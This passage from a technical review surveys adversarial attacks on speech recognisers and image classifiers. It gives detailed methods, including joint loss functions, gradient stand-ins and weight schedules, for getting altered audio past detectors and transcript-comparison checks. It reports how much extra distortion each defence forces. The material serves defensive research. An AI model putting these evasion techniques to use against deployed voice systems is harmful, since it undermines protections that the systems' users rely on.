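A small step against this average lowers both losses. When the average's length reaches zero, no small step lowers both, and the method stops. It may stop at A, because the stopping rule doesn't depend on the thresholds. A point on the front is useful to an attacker only if both losses there are below their thresholds.

Genetic algorithms instead maintain a population of recordings, discard any that another recording beats on both losses, and vary the survivors at random. They need no gradients, which suits black-box attacks; Khare and colleagues applied a multi-objective version to speech recognisers in 2018. The attacker needs only one recording that passes both checks, but much of the computation goes into recordings that fail one. The final set of survivors is more useful to someone evaluating a defence, because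 it shows which pairs of thresholds an attacker could beat.

### Checks without a usable gradient

Every method so far except the genetic one relies on gradients, and parts of a voice system have none that help. The output of a threshold, of beam search or of rounding either stays put or jumps when δ changes slightly. (A low-pass filter is a linear operation and causes no difficulty.)

The attacker then optimises the score before the threshold instead of the thresholded decision, and the CTC loss or a similar smooth loss instead of the decoded text. For a preprocessing step, the attacker can run the real component forwards and replace it with a smooth function only when computing the gradient. If the component's output is close to its input, that function can be the identity.

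Using the identity function as a stand-in assumes that the real function returns something close to its input, which does not always hold. Tramèr and colleagues attacked an image defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture. With the identity as the stand-in, the attack left the classifier at 35 per cent accuracy. Averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions lowered this to 15 per cent. They also found that the output of one reconstruction method was not close to the original image, so the assumption was false. They conclude that the technique suits only functions that are already almost differentiable.

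Even when gradients exist, they can be misleading. In the same study, Tramèr and colleagues examined a network whose output was so jagged that each gradient was valid only over a tiny region. Its designers had claimed 50 per cent accuracy under attack for a version trained on attacked images. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 nearby points and reduced that accuracy to 0.16 per cent in 100 steps.

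A recording that passes the stand-in may still fail the real check, but the attacker can find this out by running it. It is harder to notice when a poor stand-in leads the search away from recordings that would have worked, because the evaluator sees only a failed attack and may attribute the failure to the defence.

### Transcript first, then audibility

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, combined several of these ideas in a white-box attack on speech recognition. Their second requirement was that people should not hear the perturbation. A loud sound at one frequency masks quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, so for each short window of the original recording they computed how loud an added sound could be at each frequency before a listener would notice it. The penalty was the amount by which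 the perturbation exceeded this threshold, or zero where it did not.

Optimising both requirements from the start worked badly, because a large perturbation is hard to push under the threshold while the transcript is still wrong. They therefore split the attack into two stages:

- For 1,000 iterations they ignored audibility and sought the target transcript as in the 2018 attack, under an ever tighter limit on the loudest sample.
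- For another 4,000 iterations they removed that limit and added the hearing penalty with a small weight of 0.05. Every 20 iterations they raised the weight by a fifth if the transcript was still right, and every 50 they lowered it by a fifth if it was wrong.

The attack computed its gradients from a smooth loss and used the decoded transcript to determine when to change the weight λ. This addresses both the unknown value of λ and the gap between the smooth loss and the real check.

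They tested the attack on 1,000 clips of read English, each with a target sentence about as long as the original. Lingvo, an attention-based recogniser, returned the exact target every time, whereas it transcribed only 58.6 per cent of the unaltered clips without an error.

The human study had 80 participants recruited online, three of whom were excluded for failing control questions. When asked whether a single clip contained any noise, listeners reported noise in 19 per cent of the originals, 23 per cent of the new examples and 66 per cent of examples made with the 2018 attack. The difference between the originals and the new examples was not statistically significant. It was easier to hear when the clips were compared side by side, where listeners picked the original as more natural 66 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. They judged the original and altered clips identical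 76 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for two copies of the same file.

This is good evidence that a second requirement need not reduce success on the transcript, but this particular requirement was unusually convenient. The hearing threshold depends only on the original recording, so it stays fixed while δ changes. A detector's response to δ comes from a neural network and may be far less regular. Qin and colleagues also aimed to reduce audibility rather than to pass a test of it, and they do not report what share of recordings stayed entirely below the threshold.

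The attack became harder with a third requirement, that the examples also work in rooms with echoes. The inaudible examples never worked in simulated rooms of this kind. Examples optimised for such rooms, without a penalty for audible noise, succeeded 63 per cent of the time, but every listener in the noise test heard noise in them. After further optimisation for both goals, success fell to about 50 per cent, and 83 per cent of listeners still heard noise. The combined procedure took 16,000 iterations, compared with 5,000 for the inaudible examples.

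### Image detectors from 2017 to 2021

Many researchers expect little from a second check, largely because of older work on images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker did not know about them. Against attacks tailored to each detector, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

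One of the ten was a separate network trained to tell altered images from genuine ones. It caught 98 per cent of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. Using the merged function described above, Carlini and Wagner beat the classifier and the detector together on every attempt. The mean distortion rose from 2.05 for the classifier alone to 2.31 for both, or about 1 dB. Because the unaltered image already passes the detector, this rise directly estimates the extra distortion needed to beat the detector as well. On small colour photographs the rise was below 5 per cent, or less than half a decibel.

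Combining more defences did not help much either. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, studied two defences whose components were designed to complement each other and a third that combined three independent detectors. An adaptive attacker defeated all three with low distortion.

By 2021 the detectors were more elaborate. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four that nobody had yet broken, choosing a random wrong class as the target for each image. The table gives the attacks' success rates when no pixel could change by more than 1 per cent of the brightness range and the detector flagged 5 per cent of genuine images.

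| What the detector examines | Designers' own test | Orthogonal steps | Selective steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns planted during training | 2% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Activity in the classifier's hidden layers | 13% at most | 37.4% | 83% |
| Disagreement with a second, transformed model | 9% at most | 93.1% | 91.1% |
| Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | 98.8% | not run |

When they raised the limit to 3.1 per cent, orthogonal steps succeeded every time against all four. Their headline result of 0 per cent accuracy at a 0 per cent detection rate comes from this setting. An attack took minutes on small images and hours on large ones, using a single graphics processor.

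Neither method was always better. Orthogonal steps did much worse against the hidden-layer detector at the smaller budget, possibly because the two gradients partly pointed the same way there. For the pixel statistics, Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the original non-differentiable classifier with a small neural network, so that result is more about the statistics than the published detector. The table also gives no success rate for attacks on each classifier alone at the same budget, so it shows that joint attacks succeed but not how much harder each detector made them.

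### Detectors trained on joint attacks

A defender can respond by training the detector on the attacks that beat it. Tramèr and colleagues had already tested such a defence, which used one detector per image class. The defence's designers had tested it with an attack that tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, although it needed to fool only one. Tramèr and colleagues first got the image classified as a chosen class by a small margin, then raised the score of that class's detector alone, using 100 steps per class and a pixel limit of 8/255 (the same 3.1 per cent). Accuracy under attack fell from 30 to 11 per cent in one version of the defence and from 55 to 37 per cent in another. Doubling the steps and restarting ten times lowered accuracy by only one more point, so the defence still seems to offer some protection.

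Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) got much stronger results in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*. They trained only the detectors, not the classifiers, on orthogonal attacks of 100 iterations with a limit of 16/255. Before this training, the detectors separated standard attacks from genuine images perfectly, but joint attacks succeeded 84 to 99 per cent of the time on average, depending on the image set and the method. After training, the average success rate was 0 to 2 per cent.

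There are reasons to doubt that figure. The test used the same family of attacks as the training. Lapid and colleagues also found that attacks generally succeeded less often as the permitted distortion grew, with success rates of up to 17 per cent at smaller limits. Every perturbation allowed under a small limit is also allowed under a larger one, so a competent search cannot do worse when the limit is raised. The plateau in the attacker's loss, which they take as a sign of robustness, could equally mean that the optimiser was stuck.

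Tramèr's theorem supports the same conclusion. On one of the three image sets, a detector as robust at 16/255 as these results suggest would imply that a classifier could exceed 80 per cent accuracy at 8/255, even after subtracting false alarms and missed attacks. Tramèr and colleagues give a figure of a little over 40 per cent for a standard network trained on attacked images.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) places a detector behind classifiers trained on attacked images. Under the paper's adaptive attack, adding the detector raised the share of images handled safely from 56 to 83 per cent for the strongest classifier and from 7 to 77 per cent for the weakest. If the classifier and the detector had failed independently, the shares would have been 88 and 74 per cent, so the actual result was worse than independence predicts for the strongest classifier and slightly better for the weakest.

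The most recent test is less favourable to the defender. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) copied the classifier and trained the copy to recover the correct label from images that fool the original. The system rejects an input when the copy gives too little probability to the original's answer, with thresholds that reject about 5 per cent of genuine images. They ran three kinds of joint attack, two of them not used in the copy's training, with 80 iterations and a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel. Among attacks that fooled the classifier, 51 to 58 per cent also got past the copy.

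When the limit applied to the perturbation's total energy, which the training had not covered, about 95 per cent got past on two image sets and 38 per cent on the third. Vashagh and Razavi-Far interpret this as weakness against a different type of perturbation. The size of the energy limit may explain part of the result. On images of 32 by 32 pixels, a perturbation within the pixel limit has a Euclidean length of at most 1.74, while the energy limit allowed 3.0. The third set normally has larger images, for which the energy limit is the stricter of the two.

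## Experiments in which the second check compares transcripts

An attack on a recogniser is usually tuned to one model and one exact waveform, so a little random noise ruined the basic examples of 2018. Several defences exploit this fragility by transcribing the audio twice under different conditions and rejecting it if the transcripts differ. The second transcription may cover only part of the recording, use a filtered or compressed copy, or come from another recogniser.

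To pass, an attacker has to make one waveform produce the right words under both conditions. If *g* is the change that the defender makes to the audio, and *t*′ is the phrase that the changed audio should give, the attacker minimises

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c_1\,\ell(x+\delta,\,t) + c_2\,\ell(g(x+\delta),\,t')$$

Each further transcription puts another constraint on the same waveform and adds a term to the attacker's loss function. An unaltered recording already passes the comparison, so the added difficulty is measured against an attack on the undefended recogniser.

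### Transcribing the first part alone

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, proposed a check based on the links between neighbouring stretches of speech. It has four steps:

1. Transcribe the whole recording.
2. Cut off the first part, for instance the first half, and transcribe it alone.
3. Take the same length of text from the start of the full transcript.
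4. Compare the two, for instance by word error rate, and reject the recording if they differ too much.

The speech recogniser transcribed one genuine recording as "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and its first half as "then good bye said the raps". One of those six words differs from the full transcript, so the word error rate is 17 per cent. An attack changed the full transcript to "this is an adversarial example". The recogniser transcribed the first half of the altered recording as "thes on adequate", which shares no word with "this is an", so the word error rate is 100 per cent.

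With each recording cut at the halfway point, the check separated the 2018 attack from genuine speech with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 on Common Voice and 0.93 on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. Yang and colleagues also designed three attacks that, unlike the 2018 attack, took the check into account.

The first attack altered only the opening part of the recording and worked for one recording in 50 in each collection. The second attacked the two parts separately and joined the results, which failed. In one case the parts alone were transcribed as "this is an" and "adversarial example", but the joined recording was transcribed as "this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift", which is mostly the original sentence. Neither attack optimised the full and partial transcripts together, so the failures are weak evidence of the check's strength.

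The third attack did optimise them together, using a loss like the one above with equal weights. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, based on word error rate, as the attacker added cutting points to the loss. The random detector cut the recording at an unpredictable point between 20 and 80 per cent of the way through.

| Cuts in the attacker's loss | Detector cuts at 1/2 | Detector cuts at random |
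|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 1/2, 2/3 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

When the attacker knew the cutting point, the detector did little better than chance. It did better when the cutting point was random, and Yang and colleagues concluded that this version was robust. But each extra cutting point included in the attacker's loss function made the attack more effective against the random detector and slightly less effective against the one that cut at one half. The optimiser seems to have been poor at meeting several constraints at once, which is a weakness of the attack and doesn't necessarily show that the defence is strong.

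Tramèr and colleagues, who included this check among their 13 defences, suspected that the earlier attacks had failed because they were poorly designed. Those attacks had no limit on distortion, and an attacker who can add any amount of noise should eventually succeed. They rebuilt the joint attack, keeping a single weight for both transcript losses. They aimed the partial transcript at the start of the target phrase, because aiming it at the start of the current full transcript, which may still be wrong, would have made the two losses conflict. They also optimised for cuts at 25, 50 and 75 per cent simultaneously, and found that the result held for random cuts in between.

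Every attempt produced the target phrase and fooled the detector. The attack kept a solution only when the partial transcript matched exactly, so a stricter threshold would have helped the defender little. The median peak of the perturbation δ, on the 16-bit scale, rose from 41 for the undefended recogniser to 46 for the defended one, an increase of 1 dB. Tramèr and colleagues could not confirm what had gone wrong in the original attack, because Yang and colleagues had not released its code.

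They give no running times for either attack. Each step has to transcribe the full recording and three partial copies, which together contain two and a half times as much audio as the full recording, but they also don't report the number of steps.

Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency*, limited the perturbation in proportion to the loudness of the recording at each moment, which reduces noise in quiet passages and preserves more of the original's structure over time. They report that the resulting examples resist defences of this kind and take minutes to compute, where earlier methods took hours. The time saved comes from a different optimisation method, so it does not measure how much time the check adds. Liu and Ditzler (2020), in *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency*, also designed attacks against the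 check, because most earlier methods had not considered it. Tramèr and colleagues' 1 dB is the figure to use for the distortion the check adds.

A likely reason the second check adds little difficulty for the attacker is that the full recording and its first half begin with the same samples. DeepSpeech uses both earlier and later sounds to choose each character, so removing the second half disturbs an attack that wasn't designed for this. But a perturbation that works in the first half without relying on later sounds works for both transcripts.

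### Transforming the recording

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, kept the whole recording and changed its sound. Their detector transcribes the audio before and after a transformation and rejects it if the character error rate between the transcripts exceeds a threshold. They tried five transformations:

- *filtering*, which weakens very low and very high frequencies;
- *quantisation*, which rounds each sample to one of 64 levels;
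- *downsampling*, which keeps 6,000 samples a second and fills in the rest by interpolation;
- *linear predictive coding* (LPC), which describes each 25-millisecond window by 20 numbers that approximate the shape of the vocal tract, and rebuilds the speech by passing noise through that shape;
- *mel inversion*, which keeps only the energy in 80 frequency bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them, and rebuilds a waveform from those.

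All five transformations had an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.99 against the 2018 attack, which was not designed to evade the defence. Hussain and colleagues then ran a white-box adaptive attack on DeepSpeech, using 100 Common Voice clips and four target phrases. They minimised both transcript losses with equal weights for 5,000 steps, and tightened the distortion limit by a fifth after each success. They count a transformation as broken when the area under the curve is 0.5 or less, and the next table gives the result at the distortion limit where each one broke.

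| Transformation | Mean distortion | Rise over no defence | Exact target before / after transformation | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −45.3 dB | – | 100% / – | – |
| Filtering | −44.1 dB | 1.2 dB | 91% / 72% | 0.45 |
| Quantisation | −36.7 dB | 8.6 dB | 100% / 81% | 0.11 |
| Downsampling | −32.7 dB | 12.6 dB | 100% / 78% | 0.31 |
| LPC | −16.7 dB | 28.6 dB | 100% / 73% | 0.21 |
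| Mel inversion | −15.1 dB | 30.2 dB | 100% / 31% | 0.48 |

Defeating the filtering defence required almost no increase in the perturbation. Quantisation and downsampling required a louder one, but it was still quieter than in the average basic example of 2018. LPC and mel inversion were much harder to defeat. With the perturbation's peak limited to 500 on the 16-bit scale, which was enough to break the other three defences, the attack never produced the exact target transcript against either of them. The perturbation that broke mel inversion had a peak about 18 per cent as high as that of the speech, which is plainly audible.

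An area well below 0.5 means that the altered recordings looked less suspicious than genuine ones. The transcript of genuine speech often changes slightly when a transformation degrades the audio, whereas the attacker optimised the altered recordings so that their two transcripts would match.

The distortions are averages over all attempts, including failed ones, so the rises are approximate. Some attackers also don't need to break a defence in this sense. At −23.5 dB, a rise of about 22 dB, 72 per cent of the attacks on LPC gave the exact target before transformation, and the detector classified 72.5 per cent of recordings correctly. Half of the recordings were genuine, so if the detector accepted nearly all of those, it missed about half of the attacks.

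Hussain and colleagues do not report how long the attack took, but each step runs the recogniser twice and computes a gradient through the transformation. When they replaced the gradient of LPC with that of the identity function, the detector detected every attack, even when the perturbation was louder than the speech.

The figures for LPC and mel inversion probably overestimate the smallest perturbation that works, because the defence's designers ran the attack themselves, with fixed weights. Still, the gap between 1 dB for filtering and about 30 dB for mel inversion is too large to put down to chance, and both figures come from the same attack on the same recordings.

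### Asking a different recogniser

Using a different recogniser is a more drastic change than altering the audio. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2018) borrows an idea from software engineering, where independent teams sometimes write the same program so that a fault in one version is unlikely to appear in the others. Its system, MVP-EARS, sends each recording to the recogniser it protects and to one or more auxiliary recognisers. It converts the transcripts to phonetic codes, scores how similar they are, and passes the scores to a small classifier.

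The protected recogniser was DeepSpeech 0.1.0, and the auxiliaries were DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe. In one example, an attack hid "a sight for sore eyes" in a recording of "I wish you wouldn't". DeepSpeech 0.1.0 returned the hidden phrase, DeepSpeech 0.1.1 returned "I wish you live", and both commercial services returned the original words.

The system with all three auxiliaries correctly classified 99.88 per cent of 2,400 genuine recordings and 2,400 attacks. With version 0.1.1 as the only auxiliary, accuracy was 99.56 per cent, even though that version has the same architecture as the model under attack. An auxiliary that makes many mistakes on ordinary speech is much less useful. With Kaldi, an older open-source recogniser, accuracy fell below 80 per cent.

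None of these attacks was adaptive. Zeng and colleagues had built or collected all of them to fool version 0.1.0 alone, so the high accuracy shows that such attacks rarely transfer by accident. The defence depends on the stronger assumption that an attacker who tries to fool several recognisers at once will fail.

Zeng and colleagues tested a version of this assumption. They attacked one DeepSpeech version, then used the result as the starting recording for an attack on the other, and none of the recordings fooled both. But the second attack was not constrained to preserve the effect of the first, so it could undo it. Both versions were open source, so an attacker could have minimised the sum of their losses, as Tramèr and colleagues did for the partial transcripts. Zeng and colleagues do not report such an attack.

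They instead prepared for future attacks by simulating them. To represent a recording that fools two recognisers, they replaced the low similarity score that an attack would normally produce with a score from a genuine recording. A classifier trained only on real attacks caught 30 to 65 per cent of the simulated attacks that fooled two of the three auxiliaries. After training on simulated attacks, it missed about 2 per cent, but false positives rose from 0.04 to 3.47 per cent.

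These scores were simulated without audio, so they cannot show how loud a joint perturbation would have to be, or whether one exists. Every simulated attack also left at least one auxiliary unaffected. A recording that fooled every auxiliary would produce the same scores as genuine speech, so no classifier using those scores could detect it.

Some attacks have transferred better since then. Nafez and colleagues' untargeted perturbations carried over to fine-tuned versions of the same recogniser. Attacking MVP-EARS would be harder, because the attacker would have to force one chosen phrase on several unrelated recognisers.

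### Neural codecs

A neural audio codec compresses sound with a trained network. An encoder turns short stretches of audio into vectors, the codec approximates each vector with entries from a series of fixed lists called codebooks, and a decoder rebuilds the waveform. Each codebook approximates what the previous ones missed, so using fewer codebooks discards more detail. Codecs therefore resemble the transformations that worked best for Hussain and colleagues, and the amount of information they lose can be adjusted.

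In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) placed three neural audio codecs in front of small versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. They transcribed only the audio the codecs rebuilt and did not compare it with the original. They used three untargeted attacks, two of which were adaptive.

The non-adaptive attack limited each sample of the perturbation δ to 0.1 per cent of the recording's peak. Without a codec, it raised Whisper's word error rate from 5 to 38 per cent. With a codec at about 4.5 kilobits per second, the error rate was 9 to 11 per cent, compared with 19 or 20 per cent for the conventional formats Opus and MP3. A moderate number of codebooks often worked best, because too few damaged the speech and too many preserved the perturbation.

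The first adaptive attack used the identity function as a stand-in for the codec's gradient. Its limit was five times higher than the non-adaptive attack's, but it raised Whisper's error rate to only 7 per cent behind the same codecs. It did worse than the non-adaptive attack, which suggests that the stand-in gave a poor gradient, although the two tests used different numbers of recordings. Prescott and colleagues found that the adaptive attack made little progress on its own loss.

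For the second adaptive attack, they replaced the choice of the nearest codebook entry with a weighted average of all entries during optimisation:

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\lVert r-e_j\rVert^2/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(-\lVert r-e_k\rVert^2/\tau)}$$

Here *r* is the vector to encode, *e*_j is an entry in the codebook, and τ controls how strongly the average favours the nearest entry. Prescott and colleagues lowered τ as the attack went on, then tested the result on the unmodified codec. This attack did substantially more damage with few or moderate numbers of codebooks, and the advantage of a moderate number largely disappeared. They plot the error rates without listing the values. They note that they did not tune the schedule for τ to each codec, so a stronger attack may exist.

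Comparing transcripts would make the attacker's task harder. In these experiments, the attack succeeded if the rebuilt audio was transcribed wrongly in any way. With a comparison, the original and rebuilt audio would have to produce nearly the same wrong transcript, which is closer to a targeted attack. The study shows that neural codecs are easier to attack than simpler tests suggest, but it does not show how many decibels they would add in a two-stage defence.

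### Why some second transcriptions cost more

The second transcription can use a different model, audio with some information removed, or a random process. So far, only removing information has made attacks much harder for an adaptive attacker, and the amount removed matters less than whether the attacker can work around the loss. Filtering removes energy from known parts of the spectrum, so the attacker can put the perturbation elsewhere. Mel inversion discards fine detail at every frequency and keeps mostly the features a listener would use to understand the words. A perturbation that survives it has to change those features, so it is likely to be audible.

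Most of the added distortion may come from making the phrase survive the transformation, rather than from having to produce it in two transcripts. Yang and colleagues also attacked DeepSpeech behind simple transformations, but only the transformed audio had to give the target. On Common Voice, downsampling to 8,000 samples a second raised the distortion by 15 dB. Hussain and colleagues needed 13 dB to get both transcripts right, with harsher downsampling. The two attacks differ in other ways, but the comparison doesn't suggest that keeping the original transcript right added much distortion.

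The same two studies show that how loud the perturbation must be depends heavily on the attack. For quantisation, Yang and colleagues measured a rise of 26 dB with rounding steps of 256, while Hussain and colleagues needed under 9 dB with steps four times as large. Yang and colleagues had scaled the whole perturbation by the step size. A sample close to a rounding boundary needs only a small change to cross it, so an attack that exploits this can be much quieter.

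Choosing the cut at random did not protect the temporal dependency check, because three fixed cuts covered the range of random ones. Randomness might matter more in LPC, which rebuilds speech from random noise, but it has not had a fair test there because Hussain and colleagues fixed the noise and gave it to the attacker. Fresh noise for every recording would force the attacker to find a perturbation that works on average. For checks that use a different model, a joint attack on two recognisers, with access to both, still needs testing.

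Transformations that discard information also make recognition of genuine speech less accurate. One that Yang and colleagues tried, a neural network that compresses and rebuilds the audio, raised the word error rate on unaltered Common Voice clips from 28 to 58 per cent. A detector has to tolerate such changes, and an attacker can exploit that tolerance. With mel inversion, Hussain and colleagues set the threshold at 0.33, so a recording could pass even if its two transcripts differed by about a third of their characters.

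## Experiments in which a detector looks for traces of the attack

Comparing transcripts requires running a recogniser at least twice on every recording. A detector can instead examine a single pass for signs of an attack, either in the sound or in the recogniser's calculations. The attacker then has to make the recogniser output the target phrase without leaving those signs. The baseline is again an attack on the recogniser alone.

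### Uncertainty in the recogniser's output

Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), in *DistriBlock*, built detectors on the intuition that a recogniser's output is less certain for an attack than for genuine speech. A perturbation that is barely loud enough to work could have this effect, because the recogniser would score the target phrase only slightly above the alternatives.

DistriBlock uses six characteristics of the probabilities that a recogniser assigns to its tokens (characters or word pieces) at each time step:

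- the *entropy*, −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely;
- the median, the minimum and the maximum probability;
- the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, two measures of how much the probabilities change from one step to the next.

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. With probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17 (using natural logarithms) and the median is 0.01. With 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 and the median is 0.1. Both rise as the recogniser becomes less certain.

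For each recording, Pizarro and colleagues summarise every characteristic by its mean, median, minimum and maximum over time, which gives 24 scores. The mean over time of the median probability worked best, which surprised them, and they don't explain why. One possible reason, based on the four-token example, is that when certainty falls, some probability spreads to the unlikely tokens and raises the median. Mean entropy did almost exactly as well. Pizarro and colleagues credit Däubener and colleagues with using it in 2020 on recognisers with a small vocabulary of spoken digits.

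The simplest detector fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to one score from genuine recordings only and flags any recording whose score is improbable under that distribution. Another takes a majority vote among three to nine Gaussian detectors. A third is a small neural network that uses all the characteristics and is trained on 80 attacks and 80 genuine recordings. It adds about 20 milliseconds of computation per clip.

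Pizarro and colleagues tested the detectors on seven recognisers covering English, German, Italian and Mandarin. Against the 2018 attack, the Gaussian detector and the neural network both had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.99. The temporal dependency check scored 0.95 on the same recordings. *Noise flooding*, an older method that measures how much random noise it takes to change the output, scored 0.90. The two DistriBlock detectors had areas of 0.97 and 0.95 when the genuine clips contained background noise.

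The areas under the curve remained at 0.99 against attacks that hide the perturbation below the threshold of human hearing, so making an attack inaudible did not make it less detectable. Untargeted attacks were harder to detect. The Gaussian detector's area was 0.87 for a gradient-based attack and 0.60 for a genetic algorithm, although the genetic algorithm changed relatively few words.

### The joint attack on DistriBlock

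For an attacker who knows about the detector, Pizarro and colleagues added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\bigl[\ell(x+\delta,t)+c\,a(\delta)\bigr]+\alpha\,\bigl|\bar s-s(x+\delta)\bigr|$$

Here ℓ is the transcript loss, *a*(δ) penalises a loud perturbation, *s*(*x* + δ) is the detector's score for the altered recording, and *s̄* is the average score of genuine recordings. The weight α is 0.3.

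For each recogniser, the experiments used 100 clips of at most five seconds, each paired with a target phrase that had as many tokens as the original. Each run started from a finished attack that produced the target phrase and continued for another 1,000 steps of gradient descent. The limit on δ stayed fixed for the first 500 steps and then tightened gradually.

The joint attack produced the exact target for 97 to 100 per cent of the clips, depending on the recogniser. The table gives the average segmental SNR in decibels and the accuracy of the Gaussian detector. Half of the recordings in the accuracy test were genuine, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

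| Recogniser | Transcript-only attack | Joint attack | Loss | Detector accuracy under joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a recurrent network), Italian | 17.79 | −1.47 | 19.3 | 50.0% |
| LSTM, English | 14.91 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 51.5% |
| LSTM with language model, English | 17.50 | 3.81 | 13.7 | 35.5% |
| wav2vec 2.0, Mandarin | 22.22 | −4.28 | 26.5 | 43.5% |
| wav2vec 2.0, German | 20.58 | −12.12 | 32.7 | 49.0% |
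| Transformer, Mandarin | 31.93 | 1.24 | 30.7 | 38.0% |
| Transformer with language model, English | 27.85 | 1.99 | 25.9 | 50.0% |

The detector became useless, but the perturbation grew much louder. Its average peak rose from 0.2–3 per cent of the speech's peak to 12–59 per cent, which a listener would easily hear.

An automatic system might not be able to reject an attack recording just because its added noise is loud. Pizarro and colleagues also added everyday background noise to genuine clips, and the noisy English clips had an average segmental SNR of 2.75 dB. The joint attacks on the three English recognisers had segmental SNRs between 0.2 and 3.8 dB, so a service that accepts callers from noisy places already has to tolerate disturbances about this strong.

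The voting detectors and the neural network did little better, with average accuracies between 50 and 61 per cent. The exception was the vote among nine Gaussian detectors, which kept 90 per cent accuracy on the German recogniser. This may be partly because the attack was inefficient, since its loss penalised all nine scores although an attacker needs to fool only five of the nine detectors to win the vote.

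### A filter behind the detector

Pizarro and colleagues suggest a fallback defense that exploits the loudness of the joint attack. It removes frequencies above 7 kHz, then applies *spectral gating*, which estimates a noise threshold for each frequency band and suppresses whatever falls below it. The system then compares the transcripts before and after filtering, as WaveGuard does.

The backstop's accuracy on the joint attacks averaged 88 to 97 per cent, depending on which detector the attacker had targeted and whether the comparison counted words or characters. The range fell to 86 to 95 per cent when the genuine clips contained background noise. Accuracy was lowest on the Mandarin transformer, at 71 to 89 per cent without the noise.

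A detector can be more than 90 per cent accurate and still miss a fair number of attacks. A comparison by word error rate was 92 per cent accurate against attacks on the Gaussian detector. The threshold was set to flag at most 1 per cent of genuine clips. If it met that target, about 14 per cent of the attacks passed.

More importantly, the attacker never optimised against the backstop. The joint loss has terms for the target phrase, the loudness of δ and the detector's score, but none for the transcript of the filtered copy. The test therefore has the same weakness as the early tests of transcript comparisons, whose results were later overturned by adaptive attacks. In the WaveGuard experiments, getting past a simple filter made the perturbation about 1 dB louder. Spectral gating removes more than a simple filter does, so it may require a larger increase, but an attacker who has already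 accepted a perturbation as strong as the speech has many perturbations to search for one that survives.

### Why the decibel figures are upper limits

The optimiser may have missed a quieter perturbation that also passes both checks, so the measured losses are upper limits on the loss from having to pass the detector as well. This assumes that the transcript-only perturbation was already nearly as quiet as possible, which is reasonable because that attack is standard and well tuned.

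The limits are probably loose. The penalty |*s̄* − *s*| reaches zero only when the recording has exactly the average score of genuine speech, but a recording passes if it lies anywhere on the right side of the threshold. For a Gaussian detector that flags 1 per cent of genuine clips, the threshold is about 2.6 standard deviations from the average. When Pizarro and colleagues attacked each recogniser's best score in this way, the detector's area under the curve fell to between 0.25 and 0.43, well below chance, so the attack had shifted the scores further than it needed to.

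Six of the seven joint attacks also ended at similar noise levels, between −4.3 and 3.8 dB, while the transcript-only attacks ranged from 15 to 32 dB. This similarity suggests that the attack's settings, perhaps the limit it kept for the first 500 steps, determined the result more than the recognisers did.

In the appendix to *DistriBlock*, Pizarro and colleagues also tried raising α by 20 per cent after each success, and penalising two scores together (the mean of the median probability and the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence). On five of the seven recognisers, one of these versions reduced a Gaussian detector's performance to near chance with a much smaller loss of segmental SNR.

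| Recogniser | Loss in main attack | Smaller loss | Version | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Italian | 19.3 dB | 11.2 dB | rising α | 0.47 |
| LSTM, English | 14.7 dB | 5.4 dB | rising α | 0.53 |
| wav2vec 2.0, Mandarin | 26.5 dB | 0.3 dB | two scores | 0.52 |
| wav2vec 2.0, German | 32.7 dB | 3.0 dB | two scores | 0.44 |
| Transformer, Mandarin | 30.7 dB | 4.4 dB | two scores | 0.53 |

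On the two English recognisers with language models, neither version reduced the area below 0.74. Pizarro and colleagues dismissed the two-score attack because the detectors could still identify many of its recordings, which is true of four recognisers, where the area was between 0.76 and 0.87, but not of the three in the table.

The two-score attack does less well when measured by the peak of δ, which it raised by 1.5 dB on the Mandarin wav2vec model, 9 dB on the German one and 14 dB on the Mandarin transformer. It seems to have kept the average frame quiet but added a few loud samples.

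These recordings weaken the case for using the filter as a backstop. Pizarro and colleagues argue that the detector catches quiet joint attacks and that any others are loud enough for the filter to catch. But the two-score attack on the Mandarin wav2vec model was almost as quiet as the ordinary attack and still reduced a detector to chance. Their results for the filter come from the louder recordings.

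Other versions failed for reasons that had little to do with the detector. One tightened the limit on δ after every success from the first step, but this hardly changed the noise level or, in most cases, the detector's performance. Another penalised any difference, step by step, between the output probabilities for the altered and original recordings. This pulled the transcript back towards the original words, so the two parts of the loss worked against each other.

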